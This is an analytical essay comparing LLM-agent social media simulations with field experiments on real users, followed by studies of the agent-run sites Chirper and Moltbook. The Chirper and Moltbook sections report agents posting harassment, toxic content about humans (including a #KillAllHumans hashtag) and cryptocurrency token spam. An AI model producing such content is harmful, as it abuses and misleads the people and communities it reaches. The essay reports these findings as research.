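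According to Twitter research summarised in *Attention Inequality in Social Media* (2016), the decision to unfollow also depends on whether the account follows back, how long the tie has lasted, how informative the account is and how many contacts the two users share. Users are much less likely to unfollow someone who follows them back. *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders* (2024) notes that reciprocity may create closeness, because both users see each other's posts, or may only reflect an existing friendship. *DynamiX*'s formula includes reciprocity, but Gu and colleagues' prompts leave it out.

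Politics also affects unfollowing. *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders* cites an earlier study in which participants said they would be more likely to unfollow or block an imagined friend for posting misinformation if the friend was from the other party. This is closer to the models' assumption that disagreement ends ties, though it concerns stated intentions. People may keep following an account for a long time if they have no reason to unfollow it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that users kept following activist accounts they had discovered through the algorithmic feed even after the researchers switched it off.

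### Paying people to unfollow

Observational studies cannot show what unfollowing does to the person who unfollows. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* describes two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 participants, that gave Twitter users an incentive to unfollow highly partisan influencers. These users' feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5% compared with a control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. They also engaged with more accurate news and were more satisfied with their feeds, without using the platform less.

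In a related experiment, *The Elite Effect*, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026) used a mobile app to hide political leaders' posts from people's X feeds. Participants became less susceptible to misinformation and shared less content from unreliable sources. The app didn't change whom participants followed, so hiding posts seems to be enough to produce some of these benefits.

These results are consistent with the simulations, in which unfollowing protects opinions and helps to build echo chambers. Ana and the users in Sasahara and colleagues' model drop accounts because they disagree with them, whereas the experimenters targeted influencers because they were extreme. The formula from the start of this section allows for both effects. If Ana, at 0.37, follows three accounts and one of them is an ally at +1, that ally pulls her towards the extreme by 0.063 at each step, and dropping it would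 moderate her. Under the compatibility rule, she would rarely drop that ally while she still follows Dan, because his view is much further from her own.

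## Feed changes compared with field experiments

Researchers have run experiments on people's feeds, so some simulated feed changes can be compared with results from real users. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) simulated several ways of getting users to engage with verified news and compared one of them with a field experiment on YouTube.

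### Five versions of a news feed

Li and colleagues generated 15,000 agents on OASIS and gave each one a name, age, gender and education level, but no political views. Each agent ran on GPT-4o mini. At each of 20 steps, an agent saw 40 posts and could like, comment on or repost any of them, or follow an author, but it could not write its own posts. The posts came from a pool of about 467,000 real tweets, including 32,039 from 35 news outlets with high reliability ratings, such as Reuters and NPR. The program drew each feed at random, made about one post in ten political, and sorted the posts from newest to oldest using invented timestamps.

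The program randomly assigned each agent to one of five conditions for all 20 steps. Control agents saw the unmodified feed. In the second condition, the program replaced two randomly chosen posts with news, and in the third it replaced four. In the last two conditions, it added two news posts. One of these conditions put them in first and third place, and the other displayed them under the names of celebrities such as Taylor Swift and LeBron James, with a "Verified" label. Liking, commenting on or reposting a news post, or following the account that posted it, counts as a news engagement.

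| Condition | News posts per feed | News engagements per step | News as share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.52 | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 2.49 | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Two added under celebrity names | 2.49 | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Four news posts added | 4.46 | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Two added at the top | 2.49 | 1.618 | 40.8% |

Position in the feed had by far the largest effect. Two news posts at the top drew about seven times as many engagements as two placed at random, while doubling the number of posts raised engagement by only 60%.

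Celebrity names raised engagement by about half, mostly through reposts and follows, while likes barely changed. Follows in this condition are weak evidence of interest in news, because the account appears to belong to Taylor Swift. Every agent's prompt also included a sentence about possibly seeing posts from famous celebrities marked "Verified", which may have made the names more prominent. An ablation without that sentence would show how much it mattered.

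The effects were similar for agents of different ages, genders and education levels, but these attributes hardly influenced the agents. The largest gap between education levels was about 20%, while even the weakest treatment multiplied news engagement by more than eight. The similar effects may therefore show only that one language model behaves much the same whichever of these short descriptions it is given.

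### The comparison with YouTube

The human benchmark comes from *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024). Haroon and Magdalena Wojcieszak worked on both studies. Yu and colleagues recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users, who installed a browser extension for four weeks. During the second and third weeks, the extension played news videos in a hidden tab every ten minutes for one group. This changed the watch history that YouTube's algorithm uses, so the algorithm recommended more news. A second group saw banners about the benefits of news, which had no significant effect.

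The analysis covered the 1,188 participants who used YouTube enough during the study. Those with the hidden videos watched 1.01 more news videos per active day than the control group. A video watched over a day and a like given to a post in a 40-post feed are not comparable quantities, so Li and colleagues divided each effect by the size of the change that caused it:

dose-adjusted effect = rise in news share of engagement / rise in news share of feed

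For the YouTube users, "engagement" means videos watched and "feed" means videos recommended. The rises are in percentage points.

| | Two posts added | Four posts added | YouTube users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in news share of feed | 4.93 | 9.86 | 11.99 |
| Rise in news share of engagement | 6.55 | 10.98 | 16.29 |
| Dose-adjusted effect | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1.36 |

An agent that picked posts without regard to their content would have a ratio of 1, because news would make up the same share of its engagements as of its feed. Only the excess over 1 reflects a preference for news. Li and colleagues describe the three ratios as closely aligned, but the excess is 0.33 or 0.11 for the agents and 0.36 for people. With YouTube's dose of 11.99 points, random choice would produce a rise of 12.0 points and the agents' ratios a rise of 13.4 to 15.9, compared with an actual rise of 16.3.

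The ratio also shrinks as the dose grows, since doubling the number of added posts produced only 1.68 times the effect. The four-post condition, which is closest to YouTube's dose, has the lower ratio.

The results also depend on choices in the analysis. Yu and colleagues reported a gap of 8.73 points between the groups' news recommendations. Li and colleagues recalculated it from the raw data, using the same participants and days as the viewing figures, and got 11.99. The correction is reasonable, but the original figure would give a human ratio of 1.87. For the simulation, a linear model of the news share at each step gives smaller effects of 4.5 and 7.6 points, with ratios of 0.91 and 0.77. Li and colleagues preferred a model designed for counts because most agents had few news engagements and some had many. When they applied Yu and colleagues' regression to the four-post condition, the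 effect was 11.12 points, almost the same as their main estimate.

People and agents both engaged with additional news roughly in proportion to its supply, or somewhat more, but the similar ratios don't show that they did so for the same reasons. Watching a video takes longer than liking a tweet, the YouTube treatment lasted two weeks, and YouTube adapted its recommendations to each user throughout. The effects of these differences could have cancelled out.

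### The top of the feed

In the control condition, about 70% of engagements went to the first three of the 40 posts. Agents engaged with 85% of the ordinary posts in first place but only 0.7% of those in eleventh place or lower. The kind of post made little difference. In first place, ordinary posts averaged 0.99 engagements and news posts 0.94.

A randomly placed news post has a 7.5% chance of being among the first three, so moving it there accounts for most of the sevenfold increase. The same pattern helps explain the ratios near 1 in the YouTube comparison. If agents engage mainly with the top posts and the program places news at random, news's share of engagements will be about equal to its share of the feed.

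People also favour prominent posts. Mattis, Heitz and colleagues (2025), in *Nudges for news recommenders*, found that placing environmental news articles prominently increased how often people selected, engaged with and remembered them. But a person scrolls through a feed and may stop early, while a model receives all 40 posts in one prompt. Language models tend to use some parts of a long text more than others, and Li and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the effect. They suggest separating a post's rank from its place in the prompt. A researcher could, for example, label each post with its rank, shuffle the order of the text, and check whether engagement followed the labels or the text order. This would show whether the effect came from rank or from how the model processes a prompt.

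### Missing agents and random feeds

The analysis left out 1,165 agents that took no action at any of the 20 steps. The control group ended with 2,447 agents and the other four groups with 2,827 to 2,878. If each group started with about 3,000, the control group lost 18% of its agents and the others lost 4% to 6%.

Random assignment makes groups comparable, but removing agents because of what they did afterwards can undo this. Some agents that would have stayed idle with an ordinary feed apparently became active when it contained more news. Excluding idle agents therefore raises average engagement most in the control group, which makes the increase in the number of news engagements look slightly too small. It could also make the increase in the news share look too large, because the news conditions kept agents that might have been idle without the added posts, and these agents would raise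 the share if they engaged mostly with news. The YouTube study also excluded inactive participants, but Yu and colleagues checked for this problem and found no significant difference in inactivity between either treatment group and the control group.

The remaining agents were active in almost 99% of their steps, so agents either acted nearly every time or never did. This is possibly because each agent's memory held its last five feeds and actions, and an agent that began by doing nothing may have kept doing nothing. The prompt also encouraged activity. It included an instruction to engage with posts that interested the agent and a list of four ways to do so, but no mention that agents could simply read.

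The program drew every feed at random, so following an account had no effect on what an agent saw next. On YouTube, recommendations and viewing influenced each other. In the week after the extension stopped playing news videos, news still made up 19% of the treated group's recommendations, and its share of their viewing was about twice the level before the experiment. Yu and colleagues found that recommendations influenced viewing more strongly than the reverse. The simulation can estimate an immediate response to a changed feed, but it cannot reproduce effects that build up or persist in this way.

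### Chronological feeds

One of the six interventions on Larooij and Törnberg's simulated platform was a chronological feed, which allows a second comparison. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested such a feed on consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. Participants spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content.

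According to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*, untrustworthy content increased because Meta's usual algorithm demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation. The simulated platform had no such rule. Its standard feed favoured strangers' posts with many reposts, so its chronological feed tested only the effect of removing popularity ranking.

Activity is the clearest outcome that both studies measured, and their results differ. People used the platforms less, while the agents, which could not leave, posted and reposted at about the same rates as before.

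The simulation's largest effect, a much more equal distribution of followers, has no counterpart in the Meta trial. Guess and colleagues changed the feeds of a sample of users while everyone else kept the algorithm, so the platform's popular accounts remained popular. One of the main advantages of a simulation is that it can change the feed for the whole population, but a trial that changes only some users' feeds cannot confirm the result.

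Data from X indirectly support the simulated result. Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts that participants saw under each setting. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. An algorithm that shows people posts with nearly five times as many likes plausibly concentrates attention, as the simulated one did.

The simulation and the field evidence from X differ on partisan voices. In the simulation, the chronological feed strengthened the link between an agent's partisanship and its popularity. On X, political activists wrote 21.5% of posts in the chronological feed and 27.3% in the algorithmic one. News organisations wrote 26.7% and 11.3%, respectively. The two results are not directly comparable, because the simulation measured who gains followers and the X figures measure what users see. Still, X's algorithm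 promoted activists in a way that a rule based only on repost counts may not capture.

The effect of changing feeds also depends on which feed people started with. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the opinions of people who had been using it. This is partly because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Users who had switched to it would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than users who had never switched.

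Larooij and Törnberg started each run with no follow network and kept the same feed throughout, so their experiment compares platforms that had different feeds from the beginning. The Meta trial changed the feeds of established users. A closer simulation of that trial would let the network grow under popularity ranking and then switch some agents to a chronological feed.

### Moving hostile posts down

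Neither the Meta trial nor either switch on X had a detectable effect on polarisation. This may be because a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook it brought more political posts but fewer uncivil ones, and those changes could offset each other. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested a narrower change on 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign, using a browser extension that did not require X's cooperation.

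A language model scored each political post in a participant's feed from 0 to 8, with one point for each of eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four points counted as polarising and made up about a tenth of an ordinary feed. After three days without changes, the extension spent seven days either moving these posts far down the feed or inserting extra ones at random positions.

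Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Compared with control groups, those who saw fewer polarising posts became 2.11 degrees warmer (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals extend nearly to zero, so the effects could be very small. Neither feed change had a significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X.

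The nearest simulated equivalent is Larooij and Törnberg's bridging feed, which favoured posts that scored high on qualities such as empathy. It weakened the link between partisanship and attention. But the agents' feelings about the parties were fixed in their personas throughout the run, so the simulation could not have shown the change in warmth that Piccardi and colleagues found in people.

A simulation that measures only engagement, like Li and colleagues', gives little guidance about attitudes, even if its engagement figures are accurate. The YouTube experiment greatly increased how much news people watched without changing their attitudes, including their feelings about the parties. The X experiment changed those feelings without significantly changing how much people engaged.

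Piccardi and colleagues' data also allow a rough check of those engagement figures. People in their two control groups liked 4.5% and 5.0% of posts and reposted less than 1%. Li and colleagues' control agents made about 2.5 engagements per 40-post feed, or about 6% per post. The agents' overall rate is plausible, but they engaged mostly with the first few posts.

### Predictions made in advance

Li and colleagues knew the YouTube result before they ran their comparison. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) also uses a known result, comparing its agents' responses to two kinds of message with the results of a field experiment that Bond and colleagues published in 2012. A language model's training data may include a well-known study of that age, in which case its agents could reproduce the finding without simulating how people respond.

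Predicting the result of an experiment before anyone runs it avoids this risk and also limits the researchers' freedom to adjust the analysis. If Li and colleagues had registered their comparison before the YouTube experiment, they would have had to specify how to measure the dose, which statistical model to use and how large an error would count as a failure. A later decision could then not have determined whether the human ratio was 1.36 or 1.87. They could also have registered a simple baseline prediction, such as the ratio of 1 that random choice implies, to check whether the agents' prediction was more accurate.

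Li and colleagues recommend generating predictions first and then testing them on people. Their findings about celebrity names and top placement are good candidates for such tests, because they know of no directly comparable human study of either. Piccardi and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues both preregistered their experiments, so a simulation team could publish its forecast alongside a similar preregistration.

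A field experiment would test some of these predictions better than others. People will almost certainly engage more with four added news posts than with two, so that prediction is easy to get right. The predicted gap between four posts and celebrity names is only 0.016 engagements per step, too small for most field experiments to detect. The predicted sevenfold increase from moving news to the top is a more demanding test, because people's response should be much weaker if the agents favor the first few posts mainly because of how a language model processes a long prompt.

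## Live platforms populated by AI agents

Researchers chose the population, the personas and the length of the run in all the simulations described so far, but not on Chirper and Moltbook, two public websites where AI agents interact. Chirper, which imitates X, opened in April 2023, and Moltbook, which imitates Reddit, opened in late January 2026. On both sites, thousands of members of the public created the agents and then mostly watched. Researchers downloaded the records afterwards, so they could not rerun the site with like counts hidden or with a different language model.

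### How Chirper works

A person creates an agent on Chirper by describing its identity, interests and personality in a few sentences. The platform puts this description inside a longer prompt that instructs the model to act on its own, pursue goals and build relationships. *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model then writes a backstory and a public biography. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics in Large Language Model Agents* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) instead uses "backstory" for the creator's initial prompt, which averaged 192 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

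At each turn the model can post, reply, search the web, search for posts, check where others have mentioned it, look at trending posts, like, dislike, follow or unfollow. According to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), the platform first draws up a short list of options, such as an account to follow or some posts to like, usually from recent activity. Chirper's software therefore has some influence over who follows whom, as Y's recommender does. The agent's memory is a brief summary. If Ana meets Ben again, her prompt may include a note that their earlier exchanges went well, but not the exchanges themselves.

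Sources differ on how much control creators keep over their agents. Fadaei and colleagues write that once an agent exists, its creator can only observe it, while Zhu and colleagues mention a feature that lets creators direct an agent to comment on a particular post.

The site's language model also changed over time. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), an early study, names ChatGPT. Fadaei and colleagues report a switch to open-source models around July 2023, then a large pool of model variants, and later a move to Google's Gemini. They also name Claude 3.7 as the main model for a period that ended in April 2024, which must be a mistake, because Anthropic released that model in 2025.

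### Chirper compared with Mastodon

Zhu and colleagues compared 65,856 Chirper agents with users of the largest server on Mastodon, a decentralised site similar to X. They report over 117,000 Mastodon users in their abstract but 177,355 in their description of the data. The comparison counts comments as posts, and comments make up about four-fifths of the Chirper data.

| | Chirper | Mastodon |
|---|---|---|
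| Average length of posts up to 80 tokens | 42.3 tokens | 29.9 tokens (human users) |
| Posts with an emoji | 23.2% | 3.3% |
| Posts that mention another account | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Average share of a user's posts that disclose personal details | 42% | 23% (human users) |
| Users in the largest group whose members can all reach each other through follows | 76.4% | 26.2% |
| Average clustering in the follow network | 0.095 | 0.149 |

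Many of the agents' mentions pointed to accounts that did not exist. Zhu and colleagues looked up the mentioned names missing from their crawl and found that 99.83% had no profile. They present this as the share of all mentions that were false, but it covers only those missing names.

In the follow network, Chirper agents were more widely connected than Mastodon users but less tightly clustered. Their network also depended less on hubs. When Zhu and colleagues removed the most central 5% of accounts, average clustering fell to 0.001 on Mastodon but only to 0.060 on Chirper. Sampling may explain some of the difference in connectivity. Zhu and colleagues found many Chirper agents by tracing follows and comments from recommended accounts, which favours well-connected agents, but found Mastodon users through their public posts.

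Automated tools flagged 1.5% of the agents' posts as harassment, compared with 0.4% of posts by Mastodon's self-declared bots. Agents whose descriptions contained nothing abusive wrote 44% of the harassing posts, which Zhu and colleagues see as a failure of self-moderation. The agents' creators also mattered a lot, since the roughly 15% of agents with abusive descriptions wrote the other 56%.

On average, 16.7% of the comments on an abusive post were abusive, compared with 2.0% on other posts. Even so, 83% of all abusive comments appeared under non-abusive posts, because such posts are far more common.

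### A year of follows

Hashemi and Macy studied 32,000 English-language agents and 7 million posts from April 2023 to May 2024. To test for homophily, they converted each agent's posts into a numerical summary of their meaning and compared the summaries. Around the time of a follow, agents were on average 1.91 times as similar to the accounts they followed as to other accounts. Hashemi and Macy describe this as a preference for similar accounts, but it may also reflect the platform's short lists, since agents can only follow accounts they come across.

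Hashemi and Macy also looked for social influence. Over a year, the similarity between connected agents rose about sixfold, including among 4,805 agents without a backstory, while agents' posts drifted away from their backstories. This is consistent with agents influencing one another. But they did not track unconnected pairs over the same period, so the whole population may have been converging, perhaps because the platform changed models.

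A prediction test suggests that any influence was modest. A classifier given only an agent's backstory scored 64 out of 100 at predicting whether the agent's posts leaned liberal or conservative. Adding the posts and leanings of connected agents raised the score to 69, but homophily could produce that gain without any influence.

Thirty-one percent of the agents wrote at least one toxic post. Toxic agents connected with each other less than toxic users did in two Twitter datasets. On a scale where 0 means no sorting and 1 means complete separation, the agents' follow network scored 0.064, while the Twitter datasets scored 0.125 and 0.150. Toxic posts were often about "humans", but only 91 agents used the hashtag #KillAllHumans, while 1,833 used #AIRights.

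The political results are relevant to the party divide in earlier simulations because no researcher wrote these agents' personas. Hashemi and Macy selected 1,988 agents with clear political leanings, 1,678 liberal and 310 conservative. Ties between the two sides were 34% as common as chance would predict, compared with 53% in Halberstam and Knight's Twitter data. With groups of these sizes, 26% of random ties would cross sides, so about 9% of the actual ties did.

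However, assortativity, which accounts for how many ties each group has, was only 0.13, compared with 0.58 in human networks. The two results are consistent if conservative agents, 16% of this group, had only about 5% of the ties. In that case, cross-party ties were rare mainly because conservative agents had few ties of any kind.

The follow network resembled Twitter's in some ways. About 43% of follows were mutual, close to the figure for Twitter, and a minority of accounts had far more followers than the rest. However, Fadaei and colleagues found that the share of mutual follows rose substantially during the year, so the match with Twitter may depend on when the data end. They also found that the distribution of follower counts was close to a power law early on, like the one preferential attachment produced in De Marzo and colleagues' small experiment, but deviated from it by the end of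 the year.

Hashemi and Macy conclude that Chirper's network lacks a clear "small-world" structure because its average shortest path, 3.00 steps, is barely longer than the 2.95 of a random network with the same numbers of ties. But a small-world network is usually defined as one with paths about as short as a random network's and much higher clustering, so the similar path lengths are not evidence against a small-world structure. Fadaei and colleagues found clustering consistently above that of random networks, so Chirper probably qualifies.

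### Gendered language and unfollowing

Fadaei and colleagues asked whether agents follow others who write in a similarly gendered style. They had GPT-4o mini score each agent's posts for each week from 0 (stereotypically masculine) to 100 (stereotypically feminine). The same method correctly identified the gender of 84% of a sample of 1,000 human Twitter users. The main analysis covered 20,080 agents and 824,505 follows over 52 weeks.

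Individual agents' scores varied from week to week, but in every week agents followed others with similar scores more than expected by chance. To see whether similarity led to new follows, Fadaei and colleagues modelled the odds that one agent would start to follow another. In the first eight weeks, each increase of one standard deviation in the difference between two agents' scores reduced the odds by 17.5%. The effect then disappeared, and between weeks 17 and 32 agents slightly preferred accounts that wrote differently from them. A preference for similar accounts returned towards the end of the year.

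For influence, they used an equation of this form:

change in score = φ × own score last week + γ × average score of followed accounts last week + agent effect + week effect

A positive γ means agents move towards the accounts they follow. The agent effect captures an agent's usual style, and the week effect captures anything that changes all agents at once. The estimate of γ was clearly positive only between weeks 33 and 48. Fadaei and colleagues conclude that agents first chose similar accounts and later adapted to them, a pattern that some studies of human friendship have also found.

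The platform's move to open-source models around July 2023 could also explain why the preference for similar accounts disappeared in the window that began in late June. Fadaei and colleagues list the change of models as a limitation but attribute the weaker effect to the network becoming denser.

The gender scores may also partly measure topic. GPT-4o mini's explanations for low scores included competition and archaeology, so agents that followed others with the same hobbies would appear to sort by gender. Most agents also did not invent their gender, because creators could specify it in the profile.

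Chirper agents can unfollow accounts, but these studies did not measure unfollowing. Fadaei and colleagues' weekly networks only add follows, and Hashemi and Macy recorded follows when agents made them. Fadaei and colleagues write that agents are more likely to "form and maintain" ties with similar accounts, but their networks can't show which ties agents maintain because they never remove any. Chirper's data therefore don't yet show whether agents on their own replace dissimilar accounts, as the paired rewiring in Gu and colleagues' simulation assumes.

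### How agents join Moltbook

Moltbook is meant for agents, with people as observers. Each agent runs on its owner's software, often OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Agents use an API to read the site, post, comment and vote, and they can join or create topic forums called "submolts".

Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, call Moltbook a hybrid human–AI system and stress that people set the agents' prompts, objectives and interaction rules. Because owners run their agents separately, the population can mix many models and set-ups. People may also post directly. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, cite a Reuters report that a security flaw had exposed sensitive data and that the site had little or no way to verify whether an agent or a person ran an account.

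Moltbook reported 1.5 million sign-ups within days, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) puts the number of registered agents at over two million. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counts only about 185,000 active agents, whose activity showed many of the statistical patterns of human communities. Meta acquired the site in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

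### The reply network

Moltbook agents can follow one another, but the API gives only the number of followers, not who they are. Researchers have therefore used the site's data to build networks of who replied to whom or who posted in the same forums. These networks are not comparable with Chirper's, which consists of lasting follows.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the site's first three and a half days. The reply network had 5,981 agents and 70,145 ties, where a tie from A to B means that A replied to B at least once. Of the 63,246 pairs of agents connected by a tie, 6,899 had replied to each other, so 19.7% of ties were reciprocated. Holtz contrasts this with 30% to 70% in some human social networks. Replies on a new human forum in its first few days would be a closer comparison.

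The median agent received replies from six others but replied to only one. The mean was 11.7 in both directions, so a small number of very active agents replied to a great many others. Conversations were also shallow, since 93.5% of comments received no reply. Half of the posts that attracted any comment got the first one within 24 seconds, far faster than most people would respond.

Other studies found even lower reciprocity, largely because they measured different things.

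| Study | Period | Ties counted | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 3.5 days | Replies to posts and to comments | 19.7% |
| Price and colleagues | 12 days | Direct comments on posts only, up to 100 per post | About 1% |
| Feng and colleagues | About a month | Mutual commenting between pairs of agents | 2.9% |

Measured reciprocity depends partly on how a study counts mutual ties. If Ana comments on Ben's post and he answers her below it, Holtz counts a mutual tie, but Price and colleagues do so only if Ben also comments on one of Ana's posts. Counting connected pairs instead of ties also lowers measured reciprocity. In Holtz's network, 10.9% of connected pairs were mutual. Brief activity on the site also limits reciprocity because accounts have little time to return a reply. In Price and colleagues' data, the median account's first and last recorded actions were 2.48 minutes apart.

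Hou and Ji compared a reply network of 17,417 agents, collected on February 2, with published data on human networks. The agent network had about as many ties as a human network of that size would. The top 10% of agents received nearly half of the incoming ties, and popular agents were connected mostly to unpopular ones, a pattern that Holtz also found. Hou and Ji report that clustering was higher than in nearly all the human networks.

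Measured clustering depends heavily on the formula, however. Holtz found 0.470 when averaging over agents, but 0.043 when calculating the share of connected trios that were closed triangles. Hubs dominate the second calculation because they belong to so many trios. A comparison with human networks is only meaningful if both use the same formula, which is difficult to ensure when the human figures come from many earlier papers.

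### MoltNet and the first month

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang et al., 2026) combines ten public collections of Moltbook data into one dataset covering 148,335 agents, about 1 million posts and 3.2 million comments from January 27 to February 28, 2026. Most agents (85.6%) took part in only one forum. Almost two-thirds of posts received no comments, whereas Holtz found that 94.6% of posts received comments in the first few days.

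Much of the change may be due to spam. In MoltNet, 57.2% of all posts were commands for mbc-20, a system for creating and trading tokens on the site. On February 9, agents published 356,389 of these posts, 96% of that day's total. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact copies of others even in the site's first days. Averages over all posts therefore reflect token trading at least as much as conversation.

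Feng and colleagues also tested whether agents wrote about the interests in their profile descriptions. As a baseline, they paired posts and comments with the descriptions of randomly chosen agents, and set the threshold at the similarity that only 5% of these pairs exceeded. When posts and comments were paired with the descriptions of the agents that wrote them, 5.83% of posts passed the threshold, barely more than chance, and 11.03% of comments did. They conclude that agents, unlike people, mostly ignore their stated interests.

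However, a Moltbook description is public and may differ from the private instructions the owner gives the agent. In Michailidis and colleagues' experiment, editing the private personas changed the network, but editing the public biographies hardly did. The agents may have been closely following private instructions to create tokens.

Feng and colleagues argue that agents, like people, respond to social rewards. They calculated the share of each agent's posts that came after its most upvoted post. This was about 60% for the most popular agents but about 35% for agents in the middle of the popularity ranking. If the top post were equally likely to come at any point in an agent's history, the average would be about half, which suggests that many agents posted less after their top post.

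They also found that agents' posts became less similar to the agents' descriptions after the top post, with average similarity falling from 0.345 to 0.256. But similarity declined over time anyway, and the study had no comparison group without a popular post.

Agents on Moltbook attacked other users in a smaller share of their comments than people did in a sample from Reddit. Hostility still seemed to spread from posts to comments. On hostile posts, 13.7% of comments were also hostile, compared with 3.6% on other posts. Some of this difference could come from the topic, since a divisive one can provoke both hostile posts and hostile comments.

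### Evidence about people or about agents?

These sites avoid two weaknesses of laboratory simulations. Researchers did not choose the population to suit a hypothesis, and Chirper's data cover a year of activity. Homophily among agents also does not depend on researchers writing the personas, since it appeared on Chirper, where thousands of people wrote them.

The same freedom makes it hard to draw conclusions about people. The agents' creators enjoy experimenting with AI and did not try to represent any human population. AI, anime and cats were among the most popular subjects of Chirper's backstories. On Moltbook, some accounts seem to exist mainly to promote something. Price and colleagues identified a tight cluster of 14 accounts that all promoted the same cryptocurrency. Feng and colleagues report that another study found humans had initiated many of the site's viral episodes. Researchers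 who run their own simulation know what each prompt contains, but on these platforms thousands of owners hold the prompts.

The similarities to human networks are often too general to be informative. Holtz points out that short paths and very unequal popularity also appear in many networks that are not social. Moltbook's agents differ most from people in behavior that depends on a continuing relationship, such as returning a reply or carrying on a conversation. Chirper's higher reciprocity doesn't contradict this, because an agent can follow an account back and never interact with it again.

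I would therefore treat the two sites as evidence about a new kind of population made up of language models, their owners and the platforms' software.

The findings are also relevant to human platforms, where AI accounts operate too. Hashemi and Macy found an unusually large number of Chirper agents that had 10 to 25 followers or followed 10 to 25 accounts. Earlier studies had attributed similar spikes on human platforms to bots, so Hashemi and Macy suggest that the pattern could help detect AI accounts. This would work only if the spike comes from how language models choose whom to follow. If it comes from how Chirper offers accounts to its agents, the same models could produce a different pattern on another site.

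## Testing simulations for robustness and realism

A research team can test whether a result is robust by rerunning its own simulation with one detail changed and checking whether the result holds. Only the company behind Chirper can rerun that site with a different language model. A robust result may still be unrealistic, because a simulation can produce the same wrong result every time, so researchers also have to compare its output with data from people.

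### An audit of small changes

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) audited simulations of a two-player repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and an echo chamber on a small social network. They ran both on GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a DeepSeek model. For each test, they changed one component, kept the rest fixed and compared averages over 30 runs of each version.

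Some changes altered the simulated world, for instance by putting more posts in each feed. Others altered only how the prompt presented the same information, such as whether a persona was written as a paragraph or as bullet points. Formatting plays no part in theories of cooperation or polarisation, so if it changes the outcome, the outcome depends partly on how the model processes prompts. Michailidis and colleagues also audited simulations by deleting partisan sentences, and Zhou and colleagues did so by re-running published experiments, but both audits changed the content of the simulation.

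The largest effects came from the game, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect in each of ten rounds. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The persona included instructions to maximise long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was a paragraph and 23.0% when it was a bulleted list, a drop of 75.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 62.0 to 88.3).

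Other papers cite a swing of 76 points from *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, a May 2026 paper by the same team on the same game. Neither figure concerns social media, since the game has no posts, feeds or follows. The effect also varies by model. Switching from the paragraph to the list lowered cooperation by 77.7 points for Claude, 35.7 for Gemini and 1.3 for DeepSeek.

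The wording of the two personas differed slightly. The list put "Stay strategic and competitive" on its own line, while the paragraph ended with a clause about staying competitive. This probably didn't cause the difference in cooperation, because GPT-5.2 agents given the list's wording as a table cooperated almost as often as those given the paragraph.

Ye and colleagues also had each agent play four simple programmed opponents, such as one that always cooperates. Switching from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27.1 points on average against these opponents, compared with 75.2 points between two agents. Switching from the paragraph to the table changed it by 58.9 points against the programmed opponents but only 1.2 between two agents. Testing agents one at a time therefore cannot show how sensitive a group will be. One plausible reason is that a defection invites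 retaliation in later rounds, while two agents that start by cooperating give each other no reason to stop.

Changes to the game's wording had smaller effects. Describing defection as exploiting the other person raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points. Changing the layout of the game's history moved its cooperation by at most 6.2 points and had no statistically significant effect on the other models.

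### The echo chamber

The second simulation is closer to a social media platform. For 15 rounds, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation saw recent posts from their neighbours in a fixed network and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. Ye and colleagues measured assortativity in the reposts and replies, which is 0 when agents interact with others of the same opinion as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they interact only with those agents. The table shows how much each change raised or lowered assortativity, with asterisks marking statistically significant effects.

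| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona as prose instead of bullet points | −0.194* | −0.002 | −0.035* | −0.023 |
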